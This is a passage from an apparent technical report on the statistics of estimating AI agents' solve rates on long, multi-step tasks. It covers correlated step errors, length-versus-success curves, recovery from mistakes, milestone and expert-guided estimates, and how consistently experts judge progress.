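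The overall rates still limit the solve rate. The probability of passing both steps is at most the smaller of a₁ and a₂, and at least a₁ + a₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Similarly, for longer tasks, the solve rate cannot exceed the lowest overall rate, and the share of failed runs cannot exceed the sum of the failure rates at each step. For four steps with overall rates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the independence product is 0.36 and the solve rate must be between 0.2 and 0.5. These limits are too wide to help on a long, hard task. For ten steps with an overall rate of 0.5 each, the product is about 0.001, but the solve rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

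With more than two steps, the success rate of each step and the correlation between every pair of steps are not enough to determine the task's solve rate. Suppose two separate fair coin flips decide steps 1 and 2, and step 3 succeeds if and only if exactly one of those steps does. Each step has an overall success rate of 1/2 and every pair is independent, but no run can pass all three.

Lin and colleagues therefore compare each step with the whole run before it. Their composition-error result replaces the overall rates with conditional ones, one step at a time, and adds up the changes. For three steps, the product goes from a₁a₂a₃ to a₁c₂a₃ and then to a₁c₂c₃, which is the solve rate because c₁ and a₁ are the same. The total error is

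p − a₁a₂a₃ = a₁(c₂ − a₂)a₃ + a₁c₂(c₃ − a₃),

and longer tasks add one such term per step. In the misreading example, the terms for steps 2 to 5 are 0.020, 0.040, 0.073 and 0.131, which add up to the full gap of 0.264.

The gap between the two rates at step i is

cᵢ − aᵢ = ρᵢ √(aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)) √((1 − Rᵢ₋₁)/Rᵢ₋₁),

where Rᵢ₋₁ is the share of runs with no failure before step i, and ρᵢ is the correlation between passing step i and having had no earlier failure. If none of these correlations is negative, the independence product never exceeds the solve rate.

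The last factor in the formula grows as fewer runs remain free of failures, from 1 when half do to about 32 when one in a thousand does. Suppose a step has an overall success rate of 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.01 with success at all the earlier steps. If one run in a thousand reaches it without a failure, the step's conditional rate is 0.66. An evaluator would need a great deal of data to detect a correlation of 0.01, so when the solve rate is very small, a finding of "no significant correlation" is weak evidence that dependence can be ignored.

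The error is at most the sum of the gaps |cᵢ − aᵢ|. Lin and colleagues note that this limit soon stops being useful on long tasks. For 20 steps with a conditional rate of 0.9 each, the limit exceeds 1 once the correlation reaches about 0.13. In the misreading example, it is 1.5 after five steps.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the error. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positively correlated errors push success below the independence product, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They correctly show that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors per run, which rises from 1.25 to 4.45 in the misreading example. But a larger variance means more runs at both extremes, including more runs with no errors. Their formula would cap the solve rate in this example at 0.017, when the true value is 0.295. Confusion after an error lowers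 the overall success rates of later steps, but only through runs that have already failed.

The measurements of Khanal and colleagues do not support their argument either. Averaged over ten models, success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take at least two hours. If every five minutes of work carried the same independent risk, a success rate of 76.3% over five minutes would fall to about 0.15% over two hours. Success fell much more slowly than that. Dependence within runs could explain the difference, but so could differences between the tasks.

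Negative dependence makes the independence product too high. It can arise when steps compete for a limited resource, such as the messages the agent may send. Suppose the agent works slowly in half its runs. It then passes step 1 with probability 0.9, but has so few messages left that it passes step 2 with probability only 0.3. In the other half it hurries, and the two probabilities are reversed. Both steps have an overall rate of 0.6, so the independence product is 0.36, but the solve rate is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 in both kinds of run. Højmark and colleagues' milestone experiments allowed for this, since each saved transcript came with the number of messages the agent had left.

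*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* also allows for the product of the steps' success rates, which assumes independence, to be too low or too high as an estimate of overall accuracy. It is too low when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and too high when errors are spread across different cases or arise in the handover between steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats the product as only a baseline. With a 99% chance of success at each step, the product drops below one half at 69 steps, but dependence between steps could make the true success rate much higher or lower.

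### Differences between tasks look like dependence

The benchmark *Multi-step SWE*, in which agents build on their own earlier code, gives unusually direct evidence about consecutive steps. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, with 5 to 15 per task and an average of 8.3. Each step is a complete request, such as upgrading a program to the next version of a language, with a time budget of two to four hours. A grader scores every step even if an earlier one failed, so the overall success rates can be observed, which would not be possible if a failure ended the run.

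Nine models attempted each task four times. They passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one, a correlation of roughly 0.56 between neighbouring steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the nine, passed 56.8% of its steps and solved 18.5% of the tasks. If each step were an independent trial with a 56.8% chance of success, it would complete 8.3 steps about 1% of the time and the shortest tasks, which have five steps, only 6% of the time.

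Dependence within runs could explain this gap, but differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain all of it. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 passes each step with probability 0.94 on 30% of the tasks and 0.41 on the other 70%, and that steps within a task are independent. It would then pass 57% of all steps and solve 18% of its runs, almost exactly as observed. It would also solve 29% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, close to the observed 31.9%.

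The contrast between 70.2% and 14.1% has the same problem, and it also mixes strong and weak models. Suppose the step success rate is 0.80 for 40% of the combinations of model and task, and 0.05 for the rest. Even with independent steps within each run, 74% of steps after a pass would succeed, compared with 14% of steps after a failure. These invented mixtures show only that the averages are compatible with independence within runs, not that independence is likely.

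The benchmark's results show that solve rates differ between tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 18.5% solve rate on every task, it would solve about 56% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but it solved only 31.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.8% of its runs on tasks that required speeding up a program, but in only 1.3% on tasks that required upgrading a program through successive versions.

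Steps within a run probably also depend on each other to some extent, because most of the graders re-test behaviour from earlier steps, so a bug the agent leaves in place can fail the next step too. However, a statistical model in which only the previous result matters does not fit well. A run that starts with a pass rate of about 41%, the average early in a task, and then passes each further step 70.2% of the time would complete a task of average length about 3% of the time, but the nine models solved 8.7% of their runs on average. Something more lasting must separate good runs from bad ones, whether the task, the model or a cause that persists through the run. The benchmark's creators plan to start later steps from a reference solution, which would show how much of the failure comes from the agent's own earlier work.

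*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that GPT-4's edits in the coding agent SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Failed edits are probably more common on difficult tasks, so the lower rate does not show that one failed edit makes later edits more likely to fail.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of requests to online services, compares success on isolated subtasks with success on full chains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of single subtasks. If subtasks succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7% (90% confidence interval 45.5% to 90.9%). Some of this gap may come from the grading. Differences between tasks probably also contribute, since the results vary more between the simulated services than between the models.

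When estimating the solve rate of one task, an evaluator needs to consider whether success at one step is correlated with success at another across repeated runs of that task, not whether other tasks are easier or harder. Because tasks differ in difficulty, a benchmark's average solve rate can be many times higher than the product of its average step success rates, even if multiplying each task's own step rates gives an accurate solve rate for that task.

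### Correlations within a task

Lin and colleagues measured correlations between steps in two settings. In the simpler one, a language model answered chains of four unrelated questions, either school maths problems or trivia. It answered some chains in a single conversation and others with each question in a separate conversation. This gave four conditions, with 150 chains in each. In three of them, the average correlation between errors was close to zero, between −0.000 and 0.019. For maths problems in a single conversation, it was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159).

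Even in that condition, the dependence made little difference. Multiplying the step success rates as if the steps were independent gave 37.2%, while the model answered all four questions correctly in 42.0% of chains. Errors in the step rates mattered far more. The product of the model's own stated confidences averaged 84%, twice the true rate, because the model was overconfident about each answer.

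These weak correlations are poor evidence that agents' steps are independent. The questions were unrelated by design, so no answer depended on an earlier one and the model never had to continue from its own mistakes. Lin and colleagues expected values near zero for this reason. The interval for the one positive result only just excludes zero, and they did not correct for testing four conditions.

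Their second setting was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores by issuing text commands. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B played 134 games, usually several times each, for 512 runs of up to 50 steps. A planning program calculated how far the agent was from the goal after every step. Lin and colleagues then measured the correlation between passing a step and having passed all earlier ones. They compared only runs of the same game, which removes the effect of some games being harder than others. They repeated the experiment with 416 runs of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B.

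| What counts as passing a step | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The command is one the game allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The agent gets closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All of these correlations are positive, although the interval for 0.021 includes zero. With the first definition, the correlation for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.079 when Lin and colleagues pooled all the games, so more than half of the apparent dependence came from differences between games. The remaining correlation was small, but the composition-error formula shows that a small correlation can matter over many steps. Over 20 steps, the independence product predicted that 49.0% of runs would have no failed step, and the actual share was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the predicted share was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%. Differences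 between games may account for part of these gaps too.

The measured correlation for Qwen3.5-9B varied by a factor of eleven depending on how progress was defined. Lin and colleagues consider the most lenient definition too weak for measuring dependence, because Llama-3.1-8B met it at 96% of steps. The experts in a hybrid estimate must also decide what counts as progress. Two evaluators could study the same agent and disagree about how strongly its steps depend on each other only because one defines progress more strictly.

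### What success-against-length curves can show

Another approach ignores individual steps and measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, did this with 170 tasks, defining a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need, as if the task were a series of independent subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

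The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For the best agent in METR's data, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. He presented the constant rate as a simple starting point and did not claim that it held exactly.

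In February 2026, Ord revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New analyses had fitted curves that let the failure rate change over time, and for leading models a declining rate fit best. An agent that had got through the first hour of a task without failing seemed less likely to fail in the second. If this held within each task, later steps would tend to have higher conditional success rates than earlier ones.

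But a curve can decline without the failure rate declining in any task, as the numbers from the misreading example show. Suppose that half of all tasks suit the agent, which gets through each hour of them with probability 0.9, and that in the other half the probability is 0.1. Its average success rate is 0.5 on one-hour tasks, 0.41 on two-hour tasks and 0.365 on three-hour tasks. The chance of getting through another hour is constant within every task, but it seems to rise from 0.5 to 0.82 and then 0.89 because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly the ones that suit it. In the Forethought essay, Ord had made the same point about people with different levels of ability.

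Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved this caveat for a model in which the risk that builds up over a task of length t is proportional to tᵏ. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, declines if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Tasks may also differ in overall difficulty by any amount. Zhao showed that the curve METR fits, with slope β, can arise from any k of at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.8, for example, is equally compatible with a declining rate (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same curve.

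Different accounts of how steps fail can also produce similar curves. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post in response to Ord, the hardest subtask alone decides whether the agent succeeds. The agent's best draw from a set of random numbers must beat the task's highest draw, and longer tasks get more draws. This model fits METR's data about as well as the constant failure rate does, but its subtasks are far from independent, since the agent uses the same best draw against all of them. An agent that passes 80% of single subtasks would complete 29% of ten-subtask tasks, compared with 11% if the subtasks were independent. Ord replied that he regarded his own model as a first approximation that he expected others to beat.

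Repeated runs of the same task provide information that a single curve lacks. In the example with two kinds of task, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed with probability 0.41, because both runs face the same difficulty. If all tasks were alike and luck was independent between runs, this probability would be 0.25. Milletarì and Kundu use the same idea to divide the variation in benchmark scores into randomness between runs and real differences between tasks. Running each task more times reduces the effect of the randomness, but reducing the effect of the differences requires more tasks.

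Zhao estimates k from pairs of runs. The risk that at least one run fails is higher for a pair than for a single run, because the pair is exposed to the failure rate twice. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task has the same effect, so the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds (0.41 in the example). If the failure rate rises within a task, a smaller increase in length has that effect. In general, the length must grow by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 2.4 for k = 0.8 and 1.4 for k = 2. Comparing the success curve for pairs with the curve for single runs gives this factor, and therefore k.

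Applied to METR's data, the method does not support a declining failure rate, since none of the 95% intervals in Zhao's main analyses lies entirely on the side of decline. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five leading models indicate a rising rate, even when Zhao compares only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, the intervals indicate a rising rate for three of the five leading models with enough data, but for none of ten models when Zhao keeps only tasks whose length was measured by timing people at work rather than estimated. The evidence against a declining rate is therefore stronger in the older release.

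These results assume that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. To draw conclusions about what happens within a task, Zhao must also assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. This cannot be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length. An apparently rising failure rate could mean that errors compound as the agent works, or that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

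## Recoveries, other routes and the choice of branch

At each step of a guided run, the expert reads ten continuations and the agent carries on from one of them. The solve rate also depends on what would have happened after the other nine, which nobody observes. The Expert Completion Ratio therefore assumes that continuations the expert rejects never lead to a solved task, and that those the expert credits are all equally likely to. The estimate is too low if rejected continuations sometimes succeed, and it can be too low or too high if some credited continuations are more likely to succeed than others.

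### What recovery does to the estimate

Suppose the expert credits a share s of the continuations at a step. The hybrid multiplies its estimate by s, which treats the remaining 1 − s as dead ends. Now suppose that after a rejected continuation the agent gets back on track with probability r, and is then as well placed as if it had made progress at once. It gets through the step with probability

s + (1 − s)r.

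With s = 0.8 and r = 0.25, this is 0.85. Over 20 such steps, the hybrid estimate is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, while the true solve rate is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.4. For n similar steps, the factor is (1 + r(1 − s)/s)ⁿ. The last three columns of the table below give its value for 20 steps.

| Step rate s | Hybrid estimate | Factor if r = 0.05 | Factor if r = 0.25 | Factor if r = 0.5 |
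|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.3 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 2.7 | 87 | 3,300 |

The error is largest for tasks in which every step is hard, because the agent has more mistakes to recover from. These are also the tasks for which evaluators most need an indirect method.

Ignoring recovery can also hide differences between agents. Suppose two agents both have a step rate of 0.8 on a 20-step task, but one has r = 0.1 and the other has r = 0.4. The hybrid estimates a solve rate of 1.2% for both, but the first solves the task 1.9% of the time and the second 7.8%.

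*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the effect with a model in which recovery takes time. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, the share rises to about 60%. With these rates, the agent recovers from five in six errors before they become fatal, so the formula above gives a step rate of 0.97 + 0.03 × 5/6, or 0.995. Over 100 steps that comes to 61%, which agrees well with the model.

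In practice, an agent that recovers is rarely as well placed as one that made no mistake, since it has used up messages and may have left a mess behind. The formula still holds if r has a more exact definition. Let G be the chance that the agent eventually solves the task after a credited continuation, and B the chance after a rejected one. The solve rate from that point is

sG + (1 − s)B = G × (s + (1 − s)B/G),

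so r is the ratio B/G. On a hard task the two can be very different numbers. If the agent solves the task 1% of the time after a credited continuation and 0.3% of the time after a rejected one, r is 0.3, although an evaluator who watched a thousand runs continue from rejected continuations would see only about three successes. Using the observed success rate as r would then hide nearly all of the bias.

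### How often agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) reports the closest published measurement of B, from 2,518 runs of agents doing software engineering, terminal tasks and bioinformatics. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, counting only decisions that changed something, were wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any solution. The agents still solved the task after such a mistake in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never noticed the mistake. Because G cannot exceed 1, a B of 0.305 implies an r of at least 0.305. With a step rate of 0.8, the hybrid's estimate for 20 steps would be too low by a factor of more than four.

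Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied the narrower question of whether an agent corrected a particular error by itself. Agents corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. They completed only 60.0% of the runs in which they corrected every error. They also completed 20.6% of the runs in which they corrected none, so a real error need not prevent a solution.

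A run can even pass with the error still in place. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted agents immediately after real errors, most of them made by other agents. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 of the restarted runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of those left the original error uncorrected, in some cases leaving a duplicate payment in place. Outcome grading counts all 40 as recoveries. Whether a rejected continuation can succeed therefore depends partly on what the grader checks.

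Other results suggest that agents seldom recover. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the 12 models that Dokme and colleagues tested, corrected 21% of the errors and recovered completely from 16%. No other model corrected more than 3%. In *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected all its errors in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted six computer-use agents from points in their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Runs in which the agent recognised the mistake passed only slightly more often than the rest (15.6% compared with 12.2%).

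These low figures do not show that r is low in a hybrid estimate. Hu and colleagues took their errors only from runs that had failed, which leaves out every error that the agents had undone the first time. Many of Dokme and colleagues' errors were silent. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line is told that the change succeeded. Their definition of a complete recovery is also stricter than solving the task, because in settings with a user the agent must tell the user about the error. Dokme and colleagues also proved that 15 of their 129 errors were impossible to correct with the available tools.

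An expert also rejects continuations that do much less harm. The agent may mistype a command and correct it after reading the error message, or it may read a file it has already seen. A strict expert rejects the mistyped command and the second reading because neither makes progress, but each only uses up a message, so r is close to 1. If all the rejected continuations were of this kind and the agent had messages to spare, it would solve the task every time, but with a step rate of 0.8 over 20 steps, the hybrid would still give 1.2%.

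No single value of r applies generally, because recovery varies with the agent and the task. Duan and colleagues compared three models on desktop tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Højmark and colleagues warned in 2024 that the assumption of no recovery would become harder to defend as models improved at correcting errors. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended on the task and the environment's feedback. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes but lacked the feedback to get unstuck.

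An expert could in principle give partial credit to a continuation that looks recoverable. Duan and colleagues tested how well the situation at the moment of an error predicts recovery. Their trained predictor was right for 74% to 77% of errors, depending on the model, whereas always predicting recovery would have been right for 56% to 67%. The evidence available at that moment therefore helps, but it leaves considerable uncertainty about whether the model will recover from a given error.

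### Branches with unequal prospects

The second assumption concerns the continuations that the expert credits. For example, a task might have two steps, and the expert might credit five of ten continuations at the first, so the step rate is 0.5. The agent's chance of passing the second step is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on which of the five it follows. An unaided agent is equally likely to write each of the five, so its average chance at the second step is 0.4, and the true solve rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20.

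In a guided run, the expert sees the second step in one branch only. Following the best branch gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, which is 2.25 times the true rate. Following the worst gives 0.05. The estimates from the five branches average 0.20, so an expert who picked among the credited continuations at random would be right on average, though any single run could be far off. An expert who always picked the best one would overestimate the rate by a factor of 2.25 however many guided runs the evaluator did. If a longer task had four such choices in a row, the factors would multiply to about 26.

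Højmark and colleagues expected the most promising message to generally lead to the best outcome, and hoped that the success rate in that branch would therefore overestimate the rate in the others.

Repeated runs give some evidence that branches differ in practice. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task and measures how much the tools used in each run overlap with those used in most of the successful runs. When a model sometimes solved a task and sometimes failed it, the average overlap was 0.644 in its successful runs and 0.585 in its failed ones. Chance differences in route therefore correlate with differences in outcome, but the gap is small, and an unobserved feature of a run could cause both. The measure also treats an unusual but valid route as a deviation.

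The expert may also be unable to tell which branch is best. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and marked the error that decided each failure. In half the runs, this error had occurred by step 7. The median run was beyond recovery at around step 12 and showed the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. In Hu and colleagues' computer-use tasks, the median delay between the mistake and the first clear evidence of it was 17 steps. An expert who reads a message at step 7 has none of this later evidence, so the message that looks best to them may already contain the decisive error, although knowing the task may help them spot what the agent missed.

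Hidden errors do not necessarily bias the estimate. If the expert cannot see them at all, guided runs contain them about as often as unaided runs do. The count at the first step is then too high, but later counts in the affected runs fall once the damage shows. These effects cancel over many guided runs, as with the shared causes in the previous section, but three runs are too few to rely on this. The estimate is too high if the expert can detect some hidden errors well enough to avoid them when picking a continuation, but still credits the continuations that contain them.

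### Start states

Evaluators make a similar choice when they prepare the start state for a later milestone. In Højmark and colleagues' agent script task, the agent passed both milestones in 1% of its unaided runs. The milestone estimate was 0.1% when the second milestone started from the agent's own successful transcripts, and 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution.

Both estimates use the same success rate for the first milestone, so they differ only at the second. The agent passed the first milestone in seven of 100 separate trials. Dividing each estimate by 0.07 gives a success rate at the second milestone of about 1% when the agent starts from its own work and about 60% when it starts from the human's. Dividing the unaided solve rate of 1% in the same way gives about 14%. The human-written program was evidently much easier to continue from than the agent's own poor work. On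 other tasks, a human start can lower the estimate instead, and Højmark and colleagues saw errors in both directions in their early experiments.

The low estimate needs a different explanation. Starting from the agent's own transcripts should give the right estimate on average, but all 100 later runs began from just seven transcripts. Suppose the agent can often finish the task from one passing transcript in seven, and almost never from the others. A set of seven then contains no good transcript about 34% of the time, and the estimate is close to zero however many later runs the evaluator adds. The usual interval treats the 100 later runs as independent, so it is much too narrow.

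The measured rate of 1% is also uncertain, because it comes from one success in 100 runs. That result is compatible with any solve rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and both milestone estimates fall within this range. The 43-fold difference between the two estimates is firmer evidence that the start state matters than how far either one is from 1%.

In the hybrid, each step of a guided run starts from the agent's own messages, but an expert has picked the best of ten at every earlier step. The start states are therefore likely to be cleaner than those the agent reaches alone, but less clean than those in a human solution.

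### Routes that fixed milestones exclude

Even with perfect start states, a milestone estimate covers only runs that follow the planned sequence. Højmark and colleagues found four ways a valid solution can depart from that sequence.

The agent may complete the milestones in a different order. In one of the original Google DeepMind tasks, the milestones were signing up for an online service and then installing a software package, but the agent could install the package first. Debugging a large program may allow many orders. If an agent fixes three independent bugs in random order, a grader that accepts only one order excludes, on average, five out of six successful runs.

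A milestone may also be unnecessary. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks had a subtask with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still guess correctly one time in 12. Guessing adds little if the agent usually takes the planned route, but it can account for most of the solve rate on a hard task. Suppose the agent works out the answer properly 1% of the time and otherwise guesses. It passes the subtask in 0.01 + 0.99/12, or 9.3%, of runs, while an estimate that covers only the planned route gives 1%.

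Agents can also use a method that the task's designer did not foresee. Højmark and colleagues expected one calculation to use kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Finally, the agent may make progress that the grader cannot detect. It may fail to submit an intermediate answer, submit it in the wrong format, or work out the output of a long program without running it.

Some tasks have none of these problems. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and another order or route is hard to imagine. Højmark and colleagues recommend milestones only for narrow tasks like this, and expect fewer tasks to fit as evaluations become more complex.

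The hybrid has no predefined sequence, which largely removes the problem of order. An expert can credit the next bug fix whichever bug the agent chooses. The expert can also see a correct intermediate result that the agent forgot to submit, and can accept that an optional step was unnecessary.

The expert's idea of progress can reintroduce the other exclusions. An expert who expects kilometres per hour may mistake marathons per hour for confusion. If the agent guesses among 12 answers, an expert who checks the answers will correctly credit about one guess in 12, but an expert who judges the method will reject them all. Neither the expert nor a program can see reasoning that the agent never writes down. Rejecting a valid continuation affects the estimate in the same way as missing a recovery, with r close to 1. If the expert credits 60% of continuations at each step and wrongly rejects another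 20%, the estimate for ten steps is too low by a factor of (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18.

### Why the hybrid's estimates were mostly low

Picking the best message should push the hybrid's estimates up, but eight of the ten were below the rate measured by outcome grading. One reason is that step rates can't exceed 1 and most of the ten tasks were fairly easy for the agent, so there was little room for an upward error. The gain from a good branch also has to outweigh the recoveries that the estimate leaves out. With a step rate of 0.8 and r = 0.25, the expert's picks would have to raise the step rate to 0.85 to break even.

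The two largest underestimates show roughly how much recovery would be needed to explain them. For freon volume, the hybrid gave 0.239 and the measured rate was 0.91. If missed recoveries were the only cause, and the steps were equally hard, r would have to be about 0.93. This value is nearly the same whether the run took three messages or ten. For the scavenger hunt, the estimate was 0.367 and the measured rate was 0.79, so r would have to be about 0.76. If the choice of branch also raised the estimates, the required values of r would be higher.

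Both values are far above the published success rates after serious mistakes. Even if one of the three freon runs was unfinished and counted as zero, the other two would still imply an r of about 0.9. More likely, the expert rejected many continuations that were harmless or belonged to another valid route. These two tasks also have the largest gap between outcome and ordered grading, which supports this explanation. In about a third of the runs on each task, the agent reached the right final answer without submitting every milestone correctly and in order. An expert who expected the planned sequence would have marked down many of those runs partway through.

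## Whether experts judge steps consistently

A hybrid estimate can depend on one person's reading of several hundred continuations. Two experts may reach different counts from the same ten continuations, and one expert may become stricter or more lenient over time. Experts may also make the same mistakes, which comparing their counts would not reveal. Højmark and colleagues listed dependence on the expert as a weakness of expert best-of-N because it makes results hard to reproduce, but their own method has the same weakness. They asked the expert to count the messages that "make progress" without defining the phrase, and they did not publish a second expert's counts.

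### What counts as progress

An expert might credit a continuation if it is locally correct, meaning sensible given what the agent knows at the time. A stricter expert might credit it only if it turns out to be useful, and a more generous one might credit anything that still allows a solution. The table shows how each expert would judge ten continuations for an agent that is repairing a program and has plenty of messages left.

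| Continuations | Locally correct | Useful in hindsight | Still allows a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 repair the faulty line | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 open a plausible file that turns out to be irrelevant | yes | no | yes |
| 2 contain a mistyped command | no | no | yes |
| 1 deletes data that the task needs | no | no | no |
| Step rate | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Over ten such steps, the estimated solve rate is 2.8% under the first definition, 0.01% under the second and 35% under the third. The three experts' estimates could therefore differ by a factor of more than 3,000 even if all three judged carefully.

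Researchers who label steps have used versions of all three definitions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked experts to find only the first incorrect step in solutions to maths problems, because it is unclear whether a later step is correct if, for example, its algebra is sound but starts from a wrong value of x. An expert who overlooks an early slip in a guided run faces the same ambiguity at every later step. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators used hindsight to find the earliest decisive error that the agent had not repaired by the end of the run, so the same error could count in one run and not in another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) called a mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded after someone corrected it and adjusted the later actions to match. That definition concerns what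 a corrected run could achieve, but a solve rate depends on what this agent would actually do next.

On hard problems, a solution often succeeds despite containing a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions with right final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for the easiest set of problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest. An expert who credited only correct steps would have rejected, partway through, about half of the successful solutions to the hardest set.

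The estimate needs a step rate that none of the three definitions exactly matches. Let V be the agent's chance of solving the task from a given point in the run without help. Before the agent writes a message, V is the average of its possible values after the message. If the environment responds predictably, the exact step rate is therefore V before the message divided by V after the continuation that the expert chose. Multiplying these ratios along a solved run cancels every intermediate value. The final V is 1, so the product is V at the start, which is the solve rate.

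An ideal expert would thus give each continuation a credit of

V after this continuation / V after the chosen continuation,

and average the credits. A continuation as promising as the chosen one gets full credit and a hopeless one gets none. In the example above, the most generous definition comes closest, because a mistyped command or an irrelevant file costs the agent almost nothing. It would be too generous towards a wrong diagnosis that cut the agent's chances to a fifth, which should get a credit of 0.2. A yes-or-no count cannot record that.

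### How small differences compound

Suppose one expert credits nine in ten continuations at every step and another credits eight in ten. After 20 steps, their estimates of the solve rate are 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. This tenfold difference could arise because only one expert credits a second look at a file.

This steady tendency is called leniency, and it distorts the estimate far more than random errors of the same size. The step rates are multiplied together, so errors in their logarithms add up. A lenient expert makes the same error at each step, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, n. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with √n. The table uses an error of 0.118 per step in the natural logarithm, which is the difference between ln 0.9 and ln 0.8.

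| Steps | Factor from leniency | Typical factor from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 12,000 | 2.9 |

Averaging several guided runs reduces the effect of independent errors. It does nothing about leniency if the same expert judges all the runs.

An expert's drift falls between these cases. If an expert starts out crediting nine continuations in ten and gradually becomes stricter, reaching eight in ten by step 20, the estimated solve rate is about 3.8%, about a third of what it would have been without the drift. Drift between experiments can be just as misleading, because an expert who judges one agent in spring and its successor in autumn may report an improvement that comes entirely from a change in their standards.

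Using several experts brings a different problem, because differences in their leniency raise the average estimate of the solve rate. Suppose the true step rate is 0.85, but half of all experts give 0.9 and the other half give 0.8. Their step rates are right on average, but over 20 steps the average of their solve rate estimates is 6.7%, which is 1.7 times the true rate of 3.9%. Over 50 steps it is almost nine times the true rate. The average is too high because the lenient experts overestimate the solve rate by more than the strict experts underestimate it.

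More generally, if experts' leniency per step is roughly normal on the logarithmic scale with standard deviation τ, the average estimate exceeds the median estimate by a factor of about exp(n²τ²/2). If errors of the same size are instead independent across steps, the factor is only exp(nτ²/2). With n = 20 and τ = 0.06, the two factors are 2.05 and 1.04.

If several experts judge the same continuations, the evaluator can avoid much of this bias by averaging their counts at each step before multiplying. Averaging counts across different guided runs would be a mistake, as the faulty server example showed. Averaging across experts does not help if most of them err in the same direction.

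### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. This share can be high by luck. If two raters each accept 97% of items without even reading them, they agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

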